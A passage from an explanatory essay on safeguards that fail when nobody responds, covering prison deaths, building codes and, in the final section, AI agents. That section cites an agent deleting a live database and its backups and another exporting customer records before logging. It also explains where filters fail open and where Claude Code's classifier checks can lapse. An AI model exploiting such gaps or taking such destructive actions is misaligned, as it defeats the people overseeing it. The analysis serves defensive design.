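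The 30-second rule would have spared San Francisco's dispatchers most of their time on hold. But it covers only answering the call, and the ambulance needed the car to move. Firefighters told the city that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so a crew has to move it by hand. Similarly, a company can meet the two-minute rule by sending the order on time, even if the car is stuck behind another one.

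In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for an association of California cities, Conklin (2026) pointed out that existing law did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled car. SB 1246, which the legislature sent to the governor in late summer 2026, would require them to dispatch local technicians. According to the summary published by CalMatters, it would also require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This addresses the surge directly, though extra network capacity helps little without agents to take the requests. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have given companies five minutes to clear a blocked lane if the car could drive and 30 minutes if it needed a tow.

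The bill's critics also objected to an early provision that required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argued that this ratio ignores how often cars request help. The queue arithmetic supports the objection, since waiting times depend on the number of requests and how quickly agents answer them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough on a normal day but far too few in a blackout. A company that staffs for its average number of requests repeats the mistake of the flood pump's designer, who used the losses of an ordinary day.

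San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, along with joint exercises to test them, and Koopman has called for mock disaster drills. In a simple drill for remote assistance, several hundred parked cars could send requests at the same moment while an inspector times the responses.

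## Locked cells and staff who believe they may not open them

Passengers in a stalled robotaxi can usually open the door and get out, even if the road outside is dangerous. A prisoner in a locked cell cannot leave or fetch help. If he falls ill, he can press a call button or shout, but he still depends on the staff who locked him in to respond.

Most buildings protect people from fire by letting them walk out. NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of the US association that publishes the Life Safety Code, calls this free egress. It mentions two fires that showed the need for it, at the Triangle Waist Company in New York in 1911 and the Cocoanut Grove in Boston in 1942, where people found exits locked or blocked. Detention buildings are an exception. Cell doors normally stay locked on failure, because a door that unlocked in every power cut would release people a court has ordered held, and might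 put a violent prisoner in the same corridor as someone he wants to hurt.

That default is safe only if someone nearby can override it quickly. That person has to notice the emergency, have the key or switch, and have the authority to use it. They also have to know they have that authority, because an officer who wrongly thinks he needs permission will wait for it.

### The death of Joshua Kerr

Joshua Kerr, a 32-year-old Yorta Yorta and Gunaikurnai man, was awaiting trial at Port Phillip Prison, a privately run prison in Victoria, Australia. On 10 August 2022 he lit a fire in his cell and burned his hands and arms. Officers from the prison's Tactical Operations Group, a specialist security team, went with him to St Vincent's Hospital. He had disclosed taking methamphetamine, and at the hospital he became agitated and refused medical attention, according to Brennan's *Indigenous man's death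 in custody a "preventable tragedy," Victorian coroner finds* (2024). *Coronial inquest* (2024), a statement from VACCHO, Victoria's Aboriginal community health body, describes how the tactical officers decided to take him back to prison although medical staff had not discharged him.

In his finding of 1 July 2024, Coroner David Ryan said staff should have transferred Kerr to hospital again at about 6:40 p.m. Instead, they watched on camera as he screamed in pain. VACCHO notes that Kerr cried out that he was dying and that nobody went in to check on him.

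Kerr became unresponsive at about 8:02 p.m. The medical alarm followed at about 8:10, and staff opened the door at 8:18. *Inquest hears correctional officers refused to open cell door at request of nurse* (Brennan, 2024) reports evidence that officers would not open the door even as he lay unconscious. The inquest also heard that a tactical officer had thought Kerr was "putting it on".

Eight of the 16 minutes passed before the alarm and eight after it. Either raising the alarm at 8:02 or opening the door as soon as the alarm sounded would alone have saved eight minutes, but the door would still not have opened until 8:10. Staff needed to do both to reach him promptly.

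The two delays were probably connected. An officer who believes he isn't allowed to enter the cell cannot shake a prisoner's shoulder or feel for a pulse, so he has to judge from a camera or through a hatch whether the man is unconscious, asleep or pretending. That takes longer, and he may wait until he is sure before raising an alarm.

### A directive that nobody had written down

Staff understood that only a tactical team could be present when Kerr's door opened, but the procedure allowed others to enter to save a life. The coroner found that neither the procedure nor this exception appeared in any written policy, so an unsure officer could not look them up. Staff who learn a rule by word of mouth can easily remember "only the tactical team" and forget the exception.

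Nobody had told the tactical team on duty that night about the directive either, so the team had no particular reason to stay close to Kerr's cell. The staff nearby were relying on that team.

Writing the exception down would have given Port Phillip's managers something to teach and test. It would also have let the nurse point to the rule instead of having to persuade officers that their judgement was wrong. It would not have been enough on its own, because closed prisons in England and Wales have a similar written exception and night staff there have not always understood it.

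The coroner thought it reasonable for staff to be cautious about their own safety. Kerr had set a fire that day and had been agitated, and an officer who went in alone might have been attacked. Some prisoners pretend to be ill. A rule that ignored these risks would be unfair to staff, and they would probably not follow it.

The risk changed during the evening, though. The directive made sense while the man was agitated, but much less once he had stopped responding. Under the decision rule for refusing or permitting an action, entry was then less likely to lead to an attack, and staying outside was likely to do far more harm. The restriction needed a stated end condition, such as the prisoner not answering and not moving. An exception "to save a life" is harder to apply because the officer has to diagnose the emergency before he knows that the exception covers it.

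A manager can also keep the restriction and reduce the delay it causes. If the tactical team needs six minutes to reach a cell, requiring officers to wait for the team can delay a rescue by up to six minutes. The manager could station the team on the unit while the restriction is in force. If she cannot spare the team, she could equip the unit's own officers to go in together.

The locked door was not the only cause of Kerr's death and may not have been the main one. At 6:40 p.m. he was still responsive, and more than 80 minutes passed before he stopped responding. If staff had sent him to hospital at 6:40, nobody would have needed to decide whether to open the door. The coroner also found that staff were reluctant to challenge the tactical team. This reluctance could have affected both the hospital transfer and the opening of the cell. Opening the door at 8:02 would have given Kerr a better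 chance, but the timings are not enough to establish that he would have lived.

### What the prison should have recorded

A review of the death recommended that each directive of this kind show its author, time of issue, review date and expiry. Staff outside a cell at night might have needed any of these details. For example, a directive could read: "Open this cell only with the tactical team present. Duty manager, 5:30 p.m. Review at 7:30 p.m. Expires at 11:30 p.m."

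The author's name lets an officer who doubts the directive know whom to call. The coroner's finding is inconsistent about who gave the direction in Kerr's case, and a one-line log entry would have settled this. If two directives conflict, the time shows which is newer. The review date prompts someone to check whether the prisoner's condition still justifies the restriction.

If a directive has an expiry time, the ordinary rules return unless someone renews it, so a restriction that a manager imposed for an evening cannot continue for weeks because everyone forgot about it. But a prisoner may still be violent when the directive expires at 11:30 p.m., and staff might then open his door without the protection they need. The person taking over the shift should therefore have to renew or cancel the directive before it expires.

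A directive could have all four details correct and still omit the exception for saving life, and the night team might not read it. A useful directive needs at least two more entries, one stating when staff may enter a cell without the team and one naming the people who have confirmed that they know about it.

Five of the coroner's seven recommendations were for G4S, the company running the prison, and its health service. One was for St Vincent's Hospital and one was for Corrections Victoria, the state's prison authority. He wanted Corrections Victoria to train correctional and medical staff together, so that they would understand each other's authority and be less hindered by hierarchy.

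The Department of Justice and Community Safety (2024) accepted this recommendation "in principle" on 6 September 2024. The department said it had already set minimum expectations for joint briefings and training exercises, and had clarified how staff should share health information and escalate concerns about a prisoner whose health is getting worse. Some of this is in a new instruction on prisoner health, issued in August 2024.

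These changes address the reluctance to speak up, and a nurse who has trained with the officers may find it easier to insist. But the department promised to identify and implement "any necessary further initiatives", which is less definite than the joint training programme the coroner had asked for. The department also did not say in its reply how it would measure success. A prison could do so by running unannounced drills on the night shift and timing how long staff take to open a door.

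### The fire at Comayagua

A fire puts everyone in a cell at risk at once and leaves less time to find out who may open the door. At 10:45 p.m. on 14 February 2012, a fire started in cell 6 of the national penitentiary at Comayagua, Honduras, and spread through five cells. It killed 362 people, including a visiting woman. About 69 people, 16% of those inside those cells, got out alive.

Early news reports said that only one member of staff had keys and that he had left in the panic. Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (2013), whose investigators visited the prison two months later, found instead that the keys were in the guardroom, in the care of one officer. Marco Antonio Bonilla, a prisoner who worked as a nurse, slept in the infirmary and so was not locked in with the others. He told the investigators that he had to persuade the officer to give up the keys, and that the officer threw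 them on the ground. Bonilla then unlocked the cells one by one, except cell 1, where another prisoner broke the lock with exercise weights. The prison's director and the officer with the keys both confirmed that Bonilla had opened the cells.

The prison had no emergency plan, although the local fire department had called for an evacuation plan in 2004 and asked the prison police for an emergency plan in 2009. About ten guards worked each shift, and the former director said they lacked radios to talk to each other. The officer with the keys therefore had no written instruction to open the doors in a fire and no easy way to ask whether to open them.

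The prison's alarm delayed the rescue. The Honduran government told the Commission that the alarm system consisted of guards firing guns into the air. Firefighters outside could not tell whether the shots were an alarm or an attack. A fire officer said his crew arrived within about five minutes of the call but waited outside for roughly ten more because they heard shooting. The former director said the first shots were a warning and that guards fired again when prisoners climbed the perimeter wall. Survivors said police shot at prisoners who were trying to escape through the ceilings.

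The fire department concluded that an open flame had accidentally set bedding or other material alight, but families of the dead rejected this. Five years after the fire, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reminded Honduras of its duty to investigate and said nobody had conclusively established the cause. This dispute doesn't affect the evidence about the keys, because the cells needed opening however the fire began.

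Overcrowding also killed people. The government put the prison's capacity at 300 to 350, and it held 852. Each cell measured about 65 square metres, and one that burned had held 107 people in bunks four levels high, along with refrigerators, curtains and goods for sale. At one person a second, the last of 107 would get out almost two minutes after the door opened. In a fire that spreads quickly, unlocking the cells quickly would have saved more people but probably not everyone.

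### The fire at Ciudad Juárez

On 27 March 2023, a fire killed 40 men and injured 27 in a locked cell at a migrant detention centre in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. Prosecutors said detainees had set sleeping mats alight to protest against their conditions. Two weeks later, Mexico's president said the person with the key had not been at the centre that day.

Three news organisations examined recordings from 15 security cameras, along with court files and interviews with survivors. Their investigation, which the Texas Observer republished as *Death Trap*, concluded that the keys were in the building throughout.

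| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 8:30 p.m. | One of the two immigration agents in charge leaves to take two children to a shelter, by his own account |
| about 9:27 p.m. | A security guard puts the key to the men's cell in his pocket |
| 9:28 p.m. | The first flames appear |
| 9:31 p.m. | A man says that they have to open the door, and a woman refuses |
| about 9:33 p.m. | Staff bring the female detainees out |
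| 9:42 p.m. | The first firefighters arrive |
| about 9:55 p.m. | Firefighters get into the men's cell |

The woman said, "We're not going to open it for them. I told them already." According to the investigation, she was presumably the other agent in charge, though the camera did not show her speaking. A guard had the key. The guards worked for a private company and the agents for the government. The guard may have been waiting for an agent's permission, but the recordings do not show what he believed. The guards' supervisor testified that they had done everything possible. According to the investigation, the images show that nobody tried to open the men's cell.

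Staff had some reason to fear opening the door. The detainees had piled the mats against the bars, and smoke filled the camera's view within seconds. Another way in led from outside through a wooden door and a metal one. One agent testified that he tried the wooden door but did not know how it opened or what locks it had. Firefighters later broke a lock to get through, and a member of staff gave them the keys only after that. A drill would have shown the agents which key fitted which door.

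Unlike Comayagua, the centre had a written plan. It required staff to sound an alarm or call the emergency number and to evacuate the whole building at once. According to the official file, staff "must have or must know" the location of the keys during their shift. Despite the plan, staff evacuated the women and left the men behind.

The remedy depends on whether the keys were missing. If nobody had a key, the centre could fix the problem by keeping a spare in a sealed box. If someone had a key and did not use it, the centre would need to make another person able and willing to open the door, and hold staff responsible for leaving it shut. Texas Standard reported that the migration institute was still blaming missing keys a year later.

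Mexico's national human rights commission held the institute responsible, finding that it had not acted to protect the detainees' lives, and urged the interior ministry to supervise detention centres, in a report translated as *CNDH Holds SEGOB, SRE and INM Responsible for Fire at Migration Center* (Schools for Chiapas). Prosecutors charged eight officials over the deaths, but only three faced imprisonment, according to Global Detention Project's *Ciudad Juarez, Chihuahua*. Two days before the first anniversary of the fire, the institute said that it was improving and modernising its detention spaces (El Paso Matters, 2024), but did not say who would be able to open the doors.

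### What US codes require of a locked building

The US Life Safety Code allows detainees to be held behind locked doors, but it requires staff to be able to release them in an emergency. iDigHardware's *prison egress* (2012), an article on a door hardware website, reproduces the relevant rules from the code's 2009 edition and from the International Building Code. Both codes are models that a state or city can adopt, sometimes with changes, and neither automatically applies to a prison in Honduras or Mexico.

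Under the Life Safety Code, a new detention building generally needs a way for staff to unlock doors remotely from a place outside the living area where they can see and hear the detainees. An officer can then open the doors without walking into smoke. If the locks are electric, emergency power has to start within 10 seconds of a power cut and last at least an hour and a half. Each door also needs a manual mechanical release. When the power fails, the doors stay locked, but staff still have the means to open them.

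A door that staff have released remotely in an emergency must not lock again when it swings shut, unless someone at the control point deliberately allows it. Otherwise, a person who turns back to help a cellmate could be trapped. The code's explanatory notes also advise staff to unlock the exit doors before the cells, presumably so people do not crowd against a locked exit.

The code allows an exception to remote unlocking in buildings where detainees' movements are restricted but not fully contained. Staff there may unlock occupied rooms by hand if they need to open no more than ten locks, with no more than two keys, to move everyone to a refuge area. They must do this as quickly as they could with a remote release.

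The International Building Code sets time limits for these duties. In buildings it classes as conditions 3 and 4, staff must be able to release the locks within two minutes, and the ten-lock exception requires them to move everyone to the refuge area within three. The two-minute limit applies "with the minimum available staff at any time", so a designer has to plan for the smallest shift, which may be one officer alone at night.

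The limit on locks makes sense if an officer needs ten seconds for each door. Ten doors take 100 seconds, which leaves 80 of the 180 seconds for reaching the doors and getting people out. A correctional officer who commented on the iDigHardware article described a unit where manual locks had replaced the electronic doors. It held about 130 men behind 65 doors, with one key and one officer on the floor. At ten seconds a door, that officer would need almost 11 minutes to unlock them all.

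Comayagua had ten cells, and in Ciudad Juárez the men were in one. A single officer with the right keys could probably have opened all of these doors within the time limits, so counting locks would not have prevented either disaster. Both places lacked someone who would start unlocking immediately, and a building inspector can't check for that by looking at the doors. The inspector can ask for a drill, and the Building Code requires regular drills and trained staff.

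Codes also protect people when nobody opens the door in time. For the most secure type of building, where staff may unlock cells by hand, the Building Code requires smoke-tight partitions between adjacent sleeping areas. The Life Safety Code requires automatic sprinklers in new detention buildings without free egress. In the time budget, a remote release shortens the reaction time, while sprinklers and partitions lengthen the time from fault to harm. Because sprinklers work without anyone's permission, they would have helped more than a second key in Ciudad Juárez, where someone refused to open the door.

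The codes let staff move people into a refuge area protected from smoke, rather than out onto the street, and keep its outer door locked as long as the keys are always available. An officer can then open a burning cell without having to decide whether to free the people inside. This addresses an objection that prison managers can reasonably raise, that easy release gives detainees a reason to start fires. In both the Kerr and Ciudad Juárez cases, a detainee had deliberately lit one.

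## Cell calls and welfare checks that nobody carries through

An officer with a key and permission to use it won't go to a cell if he doesn't know that someone inside needs help. At night he can find out when a prisoner presses a call button, or when he looks in on a round. A call works only if someone answers it and passes it to a person who can deal with it, and that person goes to the cell. Someone then has to confirm that help arrived, because otherwise the officer who took the call can't tell whether a colleague dealt with it or everyone forgot.

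### Two calls at Bronzefield

On the evening of 26 September 2019, Rianna Cleary was alone in a locked cell at HMP Bronzefield, a women's prison in Surrey run by Sodexo. She was 18, awaiting trial, and in labour without knowing it. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Independent investigation into the death of Baby A at HMP Bronzefield* (2021) gave the first detailed public account of that night. The senior coroner for Surrey later heard more evidence and corrected part of that account in *Inquest Touching the Death of Aisha Cleary* (Travers, 2023).

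The call button in each cell works as an intercom and rings in the house block's staff office, called the hub. If nobody there answers within a minute, the call goes to a communications room that is staffed day and night.

An officer in the hub answered Cleary's first call at 8:07 p.m. She swore at him and demanded a nurse, and he asked what for. She told the inquest that she couldn't have told him, because she knew only that she was in a lot of pain. The officer said he didn't know who was in the cell or that she was pregnant. In the hub he could see which prisoners were on suicide and self-harm monitoring, but not which were pregnant. The call lasted 65 seconds. Another prisoner then rang to ask for a Listener, a fellow prisoner trained to give emotional support, and by the officer's account the control room was calling him to another house block.

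He said he passed both requests to a colleague before he left. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman accepted this, but Travers found that he never handed over the request for a nurse. The colleague had arranged the Listener and logged this, but the log had no entry about a nurse. Someone in the hub had also called Cleary's cell back at 8:11 p.m. for 15 seconds, and camera footage showed that only the first officer was in the hub at the time.

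Nobody called a nurse, although one was on the house block and the nurses' station was about five metres from the hub. The first officer came back later that evening and still did nothing about the request. Once he ended the call, nothing on the system showed that Cleary was waiting.

She called again at 8:32 p.m. Nobody in the hub answered, so the call moved to the communications room, where a man was working alone on a busy night. It rang for almost 13 minutes in all. At 8:45 p.m. the call connected, then ended one second later. Several other calls had ended the same way. The man said he would never cut off a prisoner on purpose and suggested that he had cancelled the call by accident or that the system had dropped it. The prison found no reports of such a fault, and Travers could not determine what had happened.

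Cleary did not call a third time. She later told the Ombudsman's investigator that she had given up, and that by about 11 p.m. she was in too much pain to reach the button. She passed out some time after 1:40 a.m. and woke to find that she had given birth.

Staff discovered the birth after two prisoners looked into the cell at about 8:21 the next morning and raised the alarm. The baby, Aisha, was dead. The pathologist could not tell whether she had been born alive or stillborn, and Travers left the question open. An obstetrician told the inquest that if Aisha was alive when labour began, she would probably have survived with hospital monitoring.

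### Checks that other people were counting on

Staff should have been checking on Cleary whether or not she used the intercom. That morning, the deputy head of healthcare had ordered "extended observations", which meant five checks every 24 hours, two of them at night. Staff put Cleary on the right list but recorded only one check, in the morning. Overnight, the nurses checked the other prisoners on the list but not her.

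The team leader responsible for these checks told the inquest he had expected Cleary to be in the prison's inpatient unit by the evening. A bed had become free, and he had asked a nurse to help with the move. Cleary had refused to go, but nobody told him. At 7:49 p.m. another nurse answered an email from a midwife who wanted staff to monitor Cleary closely. The nurse asked for the move to take place the next morning and did nothing more that night, because she believed the house block nurse was already making the checks.

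The team leader did not follow up on the checks because he was relying on the move, while the nurse was relying on the checks and so did not hurry the move. Either could have found the mistake with one call to the house block.

Officers looked into the cell at 9:27 p.m. and 4:19 a.m. during prisoner counts. Camera footage of the evening count shows the officer finishing the landing in under two minutes, spending a couple of seconds at most of the doors. Cleary remembered being on all fours on her bed when a torch shone in. The officer, who was in her first week of night duty, said she had noticed nothing unusual and would have knocked if she had seen Cleary in that position.

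Officers doing a count have to see the prisoner move or breathe. A woman in labour does both, so Cleary could pass that test even if the officer looked properly. The officer would have needed to know that labour was possible to recognise it. Most staff thought the baby was due in November, although a midwife's measurement in August had indicated a due date between 24 September and 14 October.

Staff were also nearby for much of the night. The same officer checked two other women on the landing eight times because they were on suicide and self-harm monitoring. Cleary had told a nurse the day before that she would kill herself or someone else if her baby was taken from her. Both investigations concluded that staff should have put her on the same monitoring, in which case the officer would have checked on her too.

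Another message was misunderstood when staff finally found the baby. An officer radioed an emergency code at 8:24 a.m., but the communications officer thought his colleague was logging on to the radio system. He didn't call an ambulance until the duty governor asked for one seven minutes later. The Ombudsman said the delay made no difference to Aisha but could in another emergency. If the communications officer had to repeat each code back, the caller would know at once if it had been misheard.

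Bronzefield now checks women hourly in the last three months of pregnancy. Hourly checks would have brought someone to Cleary's door about ten times between the evening count and the discovery. The prison has also added an NHS pregnancy advice line to its telephone system, so women can get advice without going through an officer. The coroner decided not to make recommendations of his own to prevent future deaths, according to *Aisha Cleary* (2023), a statement from INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families.

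### Answering quickly is not enough

Inspectors had already warned Bronzefield about its call bells. In a survey for their inspection in late 2018, only 50% of prisoners said that staff answered within five minutes. The inspectors also saw staff end calls before the prisoner could speak, and warned that this could put someone in crisis at risk. The prison promised notices, refresher training and monthly checks, all due by July 2019, two months before Cleary's calls.

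The survey relied on prisoners' memories, whereas the call system logs every call to the second. But even exact answering times would not have revealed the worst failure. The hub answered Cleary's first call within a minute, so an auditor would have counted it as a success. If a prison measures only how fast staff answer, they have a reason to pick up quickly and hang up again.

Veronica Nelson, an Aboriginal woman, died in a Melbourne women's prison in January 2020 after repeatedly calling for help over her cell intercom. Staff answered her calls but did not escalate them (Coroners Court of Victoria, *Finding into the passing of Veronica Nelson*, 2023). Some hospitals let patients or relatives call in a separate team if they think staff are missing something, but a prisoner who presses the intercom button again will usually reach the same people.

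### Unanswered calls in New Zealand

At Christchurch Men's Prison in July 2022, a man woke to find his 67-year-old cellmate gasping. RNZ's *'Significant failure on the part of Corrections'* (2025) reports that the man used the emergency intercom at 6:39 a.m. and nobody answered. No staff were posted on the wing at night, and the last check had been at 5:30. He banged on the door until an officer came into the wing at 6:52 and heard prisoners shouting.

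She saw the older man had collapsed but left again to get help, because a policy required at least five staff to open a two-person cell. Staff started CPR about 18 minutes after the call, and the man died of heart disease. The coroner, Dan Moore, found that the delay had potentially contributed to the death, though he could not say whether the man would otherwise have lived.

About 13 of those minutes passed before anyone came, and about five more while the officer fetched her colleagues. If someone had answered at 6:39, five officers could have set out together, and CPR might have begun at about 6:44. The five-person rule would still have caused a delay, as the order to wait for a tactical team did in Joshua Kerr's case. An exception for immediate danger to life, like the one in England and Wales, could have let the officer go in alone.

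Anh Tuan Nguyen's cellmate at Mount Eden prison in Auckland first called at 6:18 a.m. on 14 September 2017. The cellmate said he must have pressed the button a hundred times. The calls went to a central control room until 7:43, when an officer who had just come on duty asked to have them switched to his unit. He answered at 7:47, and two officers and a nurse were outside the cell by 7:51, according to RNZ's *Coroner rebukes Corrections staff for slow response to suicide alarm* (2025).

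Nobody picked up for 89 minutes, and help arrived four minutes after someone did. A faster answer might not have saved Nguyen, who had taken his own life. Rigor mortis had set in by the time the nurse saw him. But seven of the eight prisoners who called the control room between 6 and 8 that morning got no answer, and any of them could have had an emergency.

The officer in charge said the control room had been very busy. From about 6 a.m. its staff had to let prisoners out for court and for work in the kitchen. The coroner, Katherine Greig, nevertheless found that they had treated calls in a "casual and cavalier fashion". She may be right about their attitude, but this rush happened every morning, and reminding staff of their duty would still leave them with both jobs at that hour. The prison could have switched the calls to the units before the rush began. Nguyen's cellmate finally got an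 answer that way, but the switch happened only because one officer asked.

Greig advised the prison service to remove any way for staff to snooze or ignore a call, to help prisons decide which calls are urgent, and to record the final outcome of each call. The service had already changed its manual on cell alarms after the Christchurch death. Moore thought that if those changes had been in place and staff had followed them, the response would probably have been faster.

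### Records of checks that never happened

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges, died by suicide at the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in New York, on 10 August 2019. In *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Custody, Care* (2023), the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined how staff had looked after him and found that several safeguards had failed at once.

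Staff found Epstein with a cloth around his neck on 23 July, and a week later the jail's psychologists emailed more than 70 employees to say that he needed a cellmate. On 8 August, the US Marshals emailed numerous staff that his cellmate was leaving the next day, but nobody assigned him a new one. One evening supervisor knew about the requirement and had been sent the Marshals' email, yet told investigators that he did not know Epstein was alone. Because the emails went to so many people, each could assume that someone else was finding a replacement.

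Staff also had to look at every prisoner in the unit twice an hour and count them all at set times. They made no rounds after about 10:40 p.m., and they skipped all five counts from 4 p.m. to 5 a.m. The two employees on duty after midnight sat about 15 feet (5 metres) from Epstein's cell, and on video they appeared to be asleep for about two hours. One of them signed more than 75 entries for rounds that nobody had made. She said she usually filled in the sheets at the start of a shift.

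The staff knew the rule, because a colleague had put a sign on the office computer saying that rounds on Epstein were mandatory every 30 minutes "as per God". Some were exhausted. An employee who helped falsify the 10 p.m. count had been at work for 22 hours by then.

Staff in the jail's control centre checked for false counts by comparing the number on each unit's slip with the official list of prisoners. Epstein's unit reported 73 prisoners at 4 p.m., although one had moved out at 3:15 p.m., leaving 72. It reported 73 again at 10 p.m., and the control centre accepted the figure. A supervisor noticed the error during the midnight count and believed she told the unit to count again. The unit's staff then put the right number on the 3 a.m. and 5 a.m. slips, but they had not done those counts either.

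The slip works as a heartbeat signal, but here staff kept sending it after the checks had stopped. A missing slip would have been safer, because the control centre needed one from every unit to complete a count and would have had to ask where it was.

The cameras could have exposed this if anyone had watched. A fault on 29 July had stopped about half of them from recording, although they still showed live pictures. Staff found the fault on 8 August but had not repaired it when Epstein died. A camera that was still recording covered the officers' desk, and its footage later helped investigators prove that the entries were false.

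The rounds, the counts and the slips all depended on the same two people on each shift, so they were not independent safeguards. The cellmate's absence also went unnoticed because the checks were missed. Anyone who had looked into the cell and knew that Epstein was required to have a cellmate would have seen that he was alone.

Prosecutors charged the two night staff with falsifying records but dropped the charges after both completed agreements to avoid trial. According to Fortune (2023), the Bureau of Prisons, which ran the jail, said it would use video to check that officers make their rounds and would require staff to tell the warden when they put someone on suicide watch. Video is better evidence than a signature because officers don't produce it themselves, but it can help prevent a death only if the cameras are recording and someone watches the footage in time.

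Records at Bronzefield were unreliable too. On the morning after the birth, a supervisor wrote a note, dated the day before, saying that staff had agreed to carry out observations on Cleary's house block. He accepted at the inquest that he had neither arranged the observations nor specifically asked for them. Software that records when each entry is typed would at least show which notes were written afterwards.

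A prison could also fit an electronic reader beside each cell door for officers to touch on their rounds. This would prove that an officer had stood there, but not that he had looked in and understood what he saw. Bronzefield's cameras confirm that both overnight counts took place. A supervisor could learn more by asking officers to write down something they can know only by looking, such as where in the cell the prisoner was.

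### Sensors in locked wards

Staff on mental health wards also have to check on people through the night, and each visit may wake the patient. Oxevision, a system used on some wards in England, monitors patients through an infrared-sensitive camera in the bedroom. Its software estimates pulse and breathing rate from tiny changes in the picture and can alert staff when a patient has been in the bathroom longer than a set time. Its maker, Oxehealth, presents it as an aid to staff, not a replacement for their observations.

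Such a system could detect between visits that a patient has stopped breathing. It gives much less information about someone who is in danger but still has a pulse. In Cleary's cell it might have shown a fast heartbeat, but staff could not have learned from it that she was in labour. A patient who is about to harm himself may have normal readings.

The larger risk is that staff stop visiting. In an invented example, visits alone catch 60 of every 100 emergencies in time, and a sensor catches 70 if staff go to the room after every alert. If the two methods miss emergencies independently, using both catches 88, because only 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% escape both. If staff rely on the sensor and stop visiting, they catch 70. If they also clear half the alerts without going to the room, they catch 35, compared with 60 from visits alone. A ward therefore has to count how often staff go to the room after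 an alert, as well as measure the sensor's accuracy.

### Closing a call only when someone has acted

A prison's call system could keep each call open until someone has gone to the cell and recorded what they found. If nobody has done so within, say, five minutes, the system would alert someone else. Cleary's request for a nurse would then have reached a second person at about 8:12 p.m., regardless of what the first officer told his colleague. Her second call, which connected for one second, would also have stayed open, whether a person or a fault cut it off.

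Cleary's house block held 140 prisoners. If 40 of them call in an evening and each visit takes five minutes, staff need 200 minutes to visit them all. Many callers only want information, which an officer can give over the intercom. If staff visit only the callers who ask for a nurse, and eight of the 40 do, the visits take 40 minutes. Cleary, who asked for a nurse, would have received a visit without having to explain what was wrong.

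In New Zealand, much would have depended on whom the system alerted. At Mount Eden, a second alarm in the control room would have reached staff who were already ignoring the first. It needed to ring in the unit, where the officer who finally answered got help to the door in four minutes. At Christchurch, the wing had no night staff, so an alarm needed to reach officers elsewhere in the prison.

Staff did speak to Veronica Nelson when she called, so her case would need a stricter test for closing a call. The prison could require a nurse or doctor to see the patient before anyone closes a medical call, and send a repeated call to someone more senior. A clinician can still misjudge an illness, but the second call would reach somebody who had not decided that the first one could wait.

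Epstein is not known to have called for help that night, so there was no call to keep open. Staff who sign for rounds in advance could also mark a call as finished without leaving their desks. Where possible, someone other than the person responsible for a call or check should confirm that it was done. A prisoner who asked for a nurse can say over the intercom whether one came. Because sleeping or unconscious prisoners can't confirm anything, a supervisor also has to visit some cells unannounced and compare what she finds with the officers' records.

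## AI agents whose checks or approvals are unavailable

An AI agent can do serious damage before anyone notices. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Nobody can intervene that fast, so the important checks on an agent have to come before it acts. Its developers then have to decide what the agent does when a check returns no result.

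### Four checks that can fail

Most agents depend on some mix of four checks. A filter examines the model's input and output text, for example to catch hostile instructions. A second AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions. A person approves the riskiest actions, and a log records what the agent did. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a design that combines several of these checks in a hospital agent. The agent can read patient records but not change them, a rules engine blocks clinicians' queries about patients not assigned to them, and a clinician must approve any change to a patient's treatment.

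Any of these checks can return an error or time out. An answer can also become outdated if something changes before the agent acts.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the filter for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The filter checks for attempts by users to make the model break its rules, among other things. Microsoft advises developers to check the filter's result for an error object, which is data reporting a fault. Developers would not need this check if Azure withheld every answer it could not filter, so unfiltered answers probably reach the developer's program. Unless the developer has written code to stop when there is an error, the program fails open and uses the unfiltered answer. An agent may run that answer as a command immediately, without a person first reading it and possibly noticing a problem, as could happen with a chat reply.

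When a filter is slow, the program must also either hold the text back or release it unchecked. The filter's result applies only to the text it checked. If an agent reads a web page twice, the second reading needs a new check because the page may have changed.

A broken log is easy to overlook because the agent works well without it. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left. An agent that cannot write to its log can usually keep reading, but it should hold back any change that nobody could reconstruct afterwards. If the log is only slow, the agent can store entries in a local file and send them later. The company should not delete log entries before someone has had time to review them.

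### When the reviewing model does not answer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most paying customers would soon start in this mode. One reason for the change is that people review poorly when requests are constant. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts.

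Claude Code's auto mode mostly fails closed. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. After ten consecutive responses without a verdict, it can end the agent's turn. If the server does not review a session at all, Claude Code provides redundancy by sending its own requests to a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, searches, file reads and edits within the agent's working folder skip the classifier, so the agent can continue with these during an outage.

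Auto mode also blocks actions that the classifier flags as dangerous. After three such blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and asks the user. If a run has no user to ask, Anthropic explains, the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working. This is reasonable if the blocked action was fetching a web page the agent can do without. It is riskier when each step depends on the one before, because the agent may continue as if the blocked step had happened.

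Auto mode is less strict with subagents, which do part of an agent's work. The classifier normally reviews a subagent's work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The classifier should already have reviewed the subagent's riskier actions one by one, so only the final check is missing. However, the note has no effect unless the main agent follows it.

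Claude Code can also treat a verdict as expired and deny the action if another program changes the action after the server has reviewed it. An approval that the user types into the conversation normally covers one named action. Typed prohibitions are less secure because the classifier finds them by rereading the conversation at every check. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload changes), the prohibition fails open without an error message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule, stored in the settings, for anyone who needs a guarantee.

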